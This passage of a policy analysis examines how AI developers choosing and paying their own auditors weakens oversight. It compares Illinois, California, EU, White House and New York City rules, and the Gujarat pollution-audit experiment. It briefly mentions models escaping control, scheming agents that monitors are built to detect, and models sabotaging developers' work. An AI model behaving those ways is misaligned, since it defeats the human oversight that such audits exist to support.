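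An auditor can also have a conflict of interest if it consults for the developer. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai describes an evaluator that gives a favourable report on safety controls it helped to design. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but Andersen's work on the Enron partnerships shows that the danger is real. Desai also notes that the White House accord's pledge to use outside auditors does not define independence or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the pledge by hiring its own consultants as auditors.

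### The case for letting developers choose

Hadfield and Clark know about these dangers and still want private firms to do most of the regulating. Under the proposal they first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods for achieving those results. Every AI company must hire one, but can choose which and can switch. A regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence.

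They argue that this would attract money and talent. Companies spend billions making AI more capable, while government engineers have neither the funding nor the incentives to develop equally advanced tools to check it. If companies had to buy oversight, investors would have a reason to back firms that do it well. Companies could choose a cheaper or quicker regulator but, in theory, not a laxer one, because every regulator would have to meet the same targets.

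Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI regulator. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips. The bureau has bipartisan support but outdated computers and too little funding. Companies may also share more with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use the information against them.

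In Ball's version, developers would volunteer for annual audits by a licensed private body. In return, nobody could sue them over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a body ignored one client's failings, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this legal protection. Ball wants this penalty to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, by giving careful developers a reason to avoid it.

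The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is clever but may not be credible in a small market. If two bodies certified all the large developers, revoking one licence would remove protection from perhaps half the industry at once. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, but officials might well hesitate to use it even then.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay for AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law and AI objects to all such proposals. Under most of them, the developer would still choose and pay the body that certifies it, so that body would have a financial reason to relax its standards. The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at risk.

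Hadfield and Clark answer this objection with the licence, through which the government raises both the chance of exposure and its cost in the inequality. How well this works depends on whether the government can measure results. It can check the ibuprofen claim by putting a few thousand questions to the chatbot and comparing the answers with the certifier's report. Measuring results is much harder for one of Hadfield and Clark's own examples, the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. There is no accident rate to monitor, so they would have a panel of experts judge whether the private testers' methods justify high confidence. A lax tester could satisfy such a panel for years without anything going visibly wrong.

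Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, so that regulators have to keep improving, but this also makes it easier for a developer to punish a harsh report by leaving. They acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers may not support enough competing regulators. They also say a government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but this benefit disappears at the frontier, where there are only a few developers. Even Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing model, concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk.

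Under this model, developers would pay for the audits, but the public would still have to pay for oversight. Hadfield and Clark say that government would need technical experts and solid funding to supervise the private regulators. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning, because the US aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft while the regulator's oversight was badly underfunded.

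How the government rewards private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies and private regulators as two populations that adapt to each other. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies learn to behave just well enough for the scrutiny they face. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. This is only a model, but it suggests the penalty for missing a danger deserves as much attention as the fee.

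### Rotation, cooling-off and other partial remedies

Even if the developer keeps paying, rules can weaken its influence over the auditor. One such rule is rotation, which limits how long an auditor may keep a client. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. The European Union requires the company to change firms, usually after ten years. With the invented numbers above and a five-year limit on the firm, a lenient report would still be profitable in the first two years. From the third year on, the remaining profit would be too small to justify the risk.

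That calculation holds only if the auditor has nothing else to gain by pleasing the developer, which is doubtful when there are so few developers. The firm might hope to return after a break, or to win work from another developer that prefers lenient auditors. A new auditor also has to learn the company's systems. Rotating only the lead partner preserves more of that knowledge, but the firm still has a reason to be lenient because it keeps the client.

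A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It addresses the risk that auditors will favor a company they hope to work for, which rules about fees don't address. Because the field is small, a long wait could keep out many of the people who understand frontier models best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. Ball would bar people who recently left the industry from the boards of private regulators, and might also cap their share of the staff.

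Disclosing fees takes little effort and lets readers see how much an auditor depends on a client, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor or who chooses one. Disclosure would help more if it also covered the contract, including the scope of the audit and the reasons for any change of auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for an auditor who asks for less access.

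A ban on other services would probably achieve the most with the least difficulty. In the invented example, it cuts the auditor's expected loss after a harsh report from $5.2 million to $1.2 million. That is still more than the expected penalty, so the ban would have to be combined with rotation or a higher chance of exposure. A large consultancy might also have to turn down profitable work in order to audit a developer, and some might decide that auditing isn't worth it.

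Under all of these rules, the developer still chooses the auditor. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, funds run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and the industry as a whole through a levy. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits in some cases, and that insurers and regulators in particular have better reasons to want accurate results. But they don't recommend any of these arrangements yet, because hardly anyone has tested them. One exception is an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which changed who chose the auditors and who paid them.

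## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

Under every law and pledge that now calls for outside audits of AI, the audited company chooses its auditor and usually pays it too, unlike in Gujarat.

Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California has passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have promised in a White House accord to bring in outside auditors, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice accept outside evaluation of their riskiest models. Two older laws have already led to published audits. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants.

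| Instrument | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides on publication | Who penalises a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The law requires access; the developer sets security rules | Developer must publish within 30 days, with redactions | Nobody under this law |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Developer, from a state register for some audits | Developer | Developer, by contract | Developer | The state, by removing the auditor's registration or designation |
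| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not specified | The code requires access, with exceptions | Mostly the developer | Nobody under the code |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | The law requires access | Platform must publish, without confidential details | Nobody under this law |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer or software vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer must publish a summary | Nobody under this law |

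### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

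Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a third-party auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and make no materially false statements about those risks. Law firms differ in how they describe the audit: DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, while Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance, a description the enacted text supports.

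The auditor may still have to look at tests of the model. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor has to check that it did so. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to run any tests or set a maximum acceptable risk. It lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, such as cybersecurity and internal use of models, and leaves the developer to decide what to promise on each. A developer can therefore get a clean report more easily by promising less.

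The audit does not cover the ibuprofen claim, because bad dosing advice would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act even if it reached thousands of parents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

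The developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or mention consulting, so it's unclear whether a firm could audit a developer that also pays it millions of dollars for advice. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to disclose the firm's own.

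The Act gives auditors stronger access than any voluntary arrangement does. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews, but the report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority, which would be hard to judge from documents alone.

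Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It may redact only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The auditor has no right to challenge a redaction, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, but the Act doesn't specify how.

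The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duties to have a framework and to be audited both begin on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little history of compliance with Illinois law to examine. They can draw on earlier records, because California already requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

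A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the first fine, so ignoring the law could at first cost no more than hiring a thorough auditor. But the bad publicity would probably outweigh any savings. Hiring a cheap auditor would be a safer way to save money, since the Act has no penalty for careless auditing.

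The Act makes a false report somewhat more likely to come to light, because it protects the developer's safety staff from retaliation if they report a violation to the attorney general. It doesn't protect the auditor's staff in this way, though they might be the first to learn that their own firm had softened a finding.

### California: a register and a voluntary designation

California's two laws, which took their final form on 9 September 2026, deal with the auditors. The first creates a public register of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't count unless a California law relied on them.

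To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, methods and accreditations. The law doesn't require the state to test the auditor's competence first, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than Illinois does. Auditors may not assess a system or process that they materially helped to design or run, which would rule out the kind of work Andersen did on Enron's partnerships. A former employee of the company who had a significant role in the subject of the audit can't work on the audit for 12 months after leaving. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply the day after it ends. Licensed accountants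 can satisfy all these rules by following their profession's standards.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it, so a customer would have to ask for a copy. The report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, so the company's board could learn how limited the audit was.

The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate private auditors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any change in its funding, but it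 doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

SB 813, a law written by Senator McNerney, establishes a way to recognise independent third-party evaluators of AI, but explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. McNerney's office describes the law more broadly, as establishing the evaluations themselves.

A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a more ambitious version of the bill, in which a new commission would have written two sets of standards for assessing AI, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for going substantially beyond them. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

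IVO designation may matter most outside California. Illinois requires a competent auditor but has no procedure for recognising one. A developer there could cite a Californian designation as evidence of its auditor's competence, and an auditor that lost its designation would have trouble winning work in either state.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company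 fixes the problems they identify.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also gave no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

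The auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it will be audited against. Early advice from the auditor might improve those standards, but then the auditor would be assessing rules it had helped to write.

The auditor's task has also become less clear. The September accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety". An auditor could do either without the other, for example by monitoring a model for months without examining the company's controls.

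Anthropic and OpenAI have probably met the deadline already through their agreements with METR, Accenture and others. Those agreements differ a good deal on access, publication and money, but all of them fit the accord because it doesn't define independence or specify who qualifies as an auditor. The accord sends the auditor's reports to the board committee, and none of its four layers includes publication.

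Desai wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. The American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC now offer a joint assessment of AI agents that combines an established review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Signatories could adopt something similar faster than a legislature could act, but the audited companies would then write the rules for their own auditors.

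### The European code and a possible federal law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more access. Developers that sign it must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models both before and after release, with exceptions for comparably safe models and for developers that search for evaluators without success. The developer still selects the evaluators. It sends the European Commission a safety report on each covered model, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

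Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The AI Act behind the code binds developers whether or not they sign, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest fine in Illinois for a single violation.

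Other American states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut has opted for a pilot of independent verification organisations, and Virginia for a study.

A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it an adequate substitute. Among other conditions, the federal rules must require independent audits on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Congress has not passed such a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act* (2026) was a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act remains a bill. Congress could also override the state laws without replacing their audits, so developers may hesitate to sign long contracts with auditors before 2028.

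### Liability shields for audited developers

Some proposals reward developers that volunteer for an audit with a liability shield, which protects them from certain lawsuits if they pass. The shield doesn't cover outside researchers, who need a research safe harbour to protect them when they test a model.

Suppose a chatbot recommends too much ibuprofen for a child, the child falls ill and the parents sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the illness. Under SB 813 as enacted, the court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

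The bill's 2025 version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, went much further. If a state-approved private body had certified the chatbot at the time of the injury, the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. To win, the parents would have needed evidence to overturn that assumption, and most of that evidence would have been inside the company. The legislature dropped the provision.

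Dean Ball's proposed liability shield would block most lawsuits instead of making them harder to win. But it covers only misuse by other people, so the parents in the ibuprofen case could still sue.

The main argument for a shield is that it gives developers a reason to accept audits that no law requires. If a developer expected to lose $20 million a year in lawsuits and certification would halve this, it could justify paying up to $10 million a year for an audit, far more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A shield also addresses the reasonable fear that injured people will use an audit's written record of a company's faults in court. Without one, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to commission an audit.

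But the same $10 million makes a harsh report more expensive for the developer. If the auditor refuses to certify the chatbot, the developer loses its legal protection, so it has a stronger reason to find a more lenient auditor. The protection also prevents some lawsuits that could reveal a bad audit, since a court can order a company to hand over internal documents the auditor never saw. In the earlier inequality, *d* goes up and *q* goes down, and both changes favour leniency. Credit rating agencies also had legal protection before the 2008 crisis.

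The downside of a liability shield depends on which harms it covers. A lawsuit over a wrong dose works fairly well, because the parents can show what the chatbot told them and the developer can afford to pay. Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway. A shield covering everyday injuries would therefore block some of the most useful lawsuits, and Ball's narrower version avoids at least part of that loss.

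California's final wording looks like the better choice while nobody knows how reliable the certifiers will be. A good audit can help a careful developer, and the parents could presumably use the same audit against a developer that had ignored a warning about doses. But a developer gains much less from volunteering under this wording, and SB 813 offers few other reasons to volunteer.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

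The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission designates a service as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. The platform has to change auditors after ten consecutive years.

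The first group of platforms published their reports in late November 2024, about 15 months after the Act began to apply to them. In these long reports, the auditor takes each of the Act's obligations in turn, explains what it tested and gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with recommendations where something fell short. If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. This rule would be worth copying, because outside evaluators of frontier models can't demand such a reply and, as the Belfer Center found, seldom get one in public.

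The overall opinions are less useful. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with a minor fault in its advertising archive can get the same result as one that fails to protect children. Readers have to go through the individual conclusions to tell the two platforms apart.

Auditors also had trouble with the Act's vaguest duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to public health or elections. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but judging whether the assessment is right requires an agreed standard, and none existed. The platforms gave auditors their own compliance benchmarks. Illinois auditors will face much the same problem when they check a developer against its own framework.

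Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters that the Commission was already investigating. That is understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left readers without an independent view where they most wanted one. The Commission has continued its own investigations, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The audits add to what the Commission knows, and it can fine a platform whatever the auditor concluded. Illinois officials can also take a developer to court, but the Act gives them no inspection powers comparable to the Commission's.

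### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Much less has been published under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

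The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, subject to anti-discrimination law. The published summaries are mostly tables of these ratios. They don't cover age or disability, or show whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

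For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs everything else in the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. An employer that disliked its audit results could also give a recruiter more say than the tool and stop publishing.

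The city did little to check whether employers were complying. In a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

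The contrast with the Digital Services Act is largely due to who decides which companies the law covers. The European Commission publicly names each very large platform, so everyone knows which reports to expect. Illinois falls between the two. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement each year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Developers' revenues are often public, but the computing power behind a model usually isn't, so officials may struggle to prove that a company missing from the list belongs on it. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fine for skipping the audit.

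## Pooled funds that choose and pay the auditor

In a pooled fund, several developers pay into one account, and an administrator who works for none of them chooses and pays the auditors. A developer therefore can't drop an auditor over a harsh report. Anthropic, itself a developer, has called for this kind of funding.

Suppose five developers set up such a fund. A formula fixes each developer's contribution, perhaps as a percentage of revenue, and each commits to several years of payments so that it can't withhold next year's money after a bad result. The administrator keeps a list of eligible auditors. Auditors must show that they can do the work and protect secrets, and they may not audit a developer they also advise. When the ibuprofen audit is due, the administrator draws a name from the list at random or picks the auditor whose skills fit best. The auditor receives a set fee, say $400,000,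 whether the chatbot passes or fails.

Having the fund choose and pay the auditor reduces *d*, the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report, to roughly zero in the inequality for lenient reports, as long as the administrator has no reason to dislike harsh reports. But the developer still grants access and may still redact the report, unless a law or the fund's rules prevent it. The administrator can remove a bad auditor from the list, but only after someone finds out that the audit was bad.

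### The Gujarat experiment

The SEC never adopted its plan to assign credit rating agencies, so the best test of this approach is an experiment with factories in Gujarat, in western India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A court order had required highly polluting plants there to file yearly audits since 1996. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board.

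The rules already included some of the partial remedies now proposed for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could bar a firm for false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (then about $480) per audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

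The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
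- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000.

Paying auditors for accuracy is consistent with the rule that a fee should not depend on the findings. An auditor earned the same whether a plant was clean or dirty, as long as the colleges' readings were similar to the auditor's.

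Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

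Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the dust limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the surplus of readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) shows that some auditors still understated pollution. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants they had drawn by lot, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

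The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average difference is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

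The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished, made nearly all the cuts. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool, the lottery, the backchecks or the accuracy pay.

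Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors at plants under the old system also became more accurate after the colleges had rechecked some of their work. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking the auditors mattered a good deal, regardless of who paid them.

The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. Backchecks would do less good if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win clients. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do a proper job if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

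The experiment didn't test a levy, because money raised for the study funded the pool. The new system also didn't increase the share of plants that filed an audit. In both groups, about three plants in ten filed none in a given year, although the law required one.

### What Gujarat and India adopted

In 2012, Gujarat's pollution board approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and backchecks, but it needed the court's permission and could not start until 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price and software assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits a plant.

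When the state expanded the scheme statewide, it left out the backchecks, one of the changes with the best independent evidence behind it. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie, which supported the original study, suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may explain this. Without backchecks, it's hard to know whether the statewide reports are any more truthful than the old ones. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme and made no changes.

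India has since written random assignment of auditors into national rules, which took effect in August 2025. Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that a designated agency will certify auditors and that the rules call for assigning them to projects at random. But the rules also list audits that a project's owner assigns, so some owners may still choose their own auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points to two more weaknesses: a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when they conflict, and nobody has to publish the audits. Four months after the rules took effect, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still listing eligible bidders to run the scheme.

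### How far the result carries over to AI

A second team can check the ibuprofen audit much as it would check a chimney reading, by putting similar questions to the same version of the chatbot and comparing the results. If the chatbot recommended an overdose in 1% of answers, an honest auditor who asked 1,000 questions would have about one chance in 23,000 of finding none. A clean report followed by a backcheck that found ten overdose recommendations would therefore be strong evidence of careless or dishonest work, provided the developer hadn't changed the chatbot in between.

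A judgement about whether a model might sabotage its developer's work is much harder to backcheck. Two competent teams can read the same evidence and disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mostly reward them for guessing what the backchecking team would conclude.

Gujarat's regulator also had strong enforcement powers, and in the year before the experiment it cut off utilities at about one plant in ten. No AI regulator in the United States punishes developers on that scale, so a pool for AI audits would be more likely to make reports more truthful than to make models safer. The gain in truthfulness might also be smaller than in Gujarat, where auditors had been inventing readings. METR, by contrast, has published conclusions that its hosts must have disliked.

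The number of auditors also matters. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and the firms interested in the new work were willing to audit more plants than there were to assign. Frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators with the necessary skills, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps three years that the developer couldn't cut short would keep most of the benefit of assignment.

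### A levy on AI spending

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an "AI Assessment Fund" in Tech Policy Press. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. It would also penalise companies that retaliated.

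Koivula and Tlaie estimated the bill at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has grown a great deal since then, so the table applies the same rate to the 2026 spending plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). For comparison, it also applies the rate to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

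| Company | Base | Size of base | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital spending, 2026 | About $220 billion | $110 million |
| Alphabet | Capital spending, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | $102.5 million |
| Microsoft | Capital spending, 2026 | About $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | Capital spending, 2026 | Up to $145 billion | $72.5 million |
| These four together | Capital spending, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | $370 million |
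| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Annualised revenue, July 2026 | $100 billion | $50 million |

The capital spending figures are upper limits, because they include things like Amazon's warehouses, while the proposed levy would count only spending on general-purpose AI. Someone would have to separate the AI spending from the rest, and if the companies did it themselves, they would largely decide how much they owed.

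Who pays also depends on whether the levy is based on capital spending or revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and rent isn't capital spending. Under the original formula, Amazon would pay the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic might pay very little. Both would pay a levy on revenue, but at 0.05% it would raise only $50 million from them. Collecting $370 million from those two companies alone would require a rate of 0.37%.

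Basing charges on revenue also has problems. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and it's hard to say how much of that they owe to AI. A developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use would pay nothing for it. The fund could instead charge for the computing power a company buys or rents, but it would have to let data centre owners deduct whatever they rent out, so that it doesn't charge for the same chips twice.

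Either sum would be large relative to the current field. AVERI's planned budget is about $460,000 a year per staff member. At that rate, $50 million would pay for roughly 110 people and $370 million for about 800. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people in the whole field in January 2026, so the larger fund would have trouble finding enough competent auditors to hire.

Koivula and Tlaie like that their levy grows automatically with investment in AI. But the cost of an audit doesn't double when a company builds twice as many data centres. It would probably be better to decide first which audits are needed and then divide the cost. If six developers each needed a continuing audit at $5 million a year, the total would be $30 million, and a formula based on revenue or computing power would only have to determine each developer's share.

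### The AI Safety Fund

AI developers already have one pooled fund, although it pays for research instead of audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the four companies and several philanthropic donors together contributed more than $10 million. That is less than a tenth of what Amazon alone might owe each year under the proposed levy.

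The fund has awarded two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Faculty AI to automate red teaming for biological risks. Such projects can give auditors better tools, but the fund doesn't assign anyone to examine a particular company's model on a schedule. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped research.

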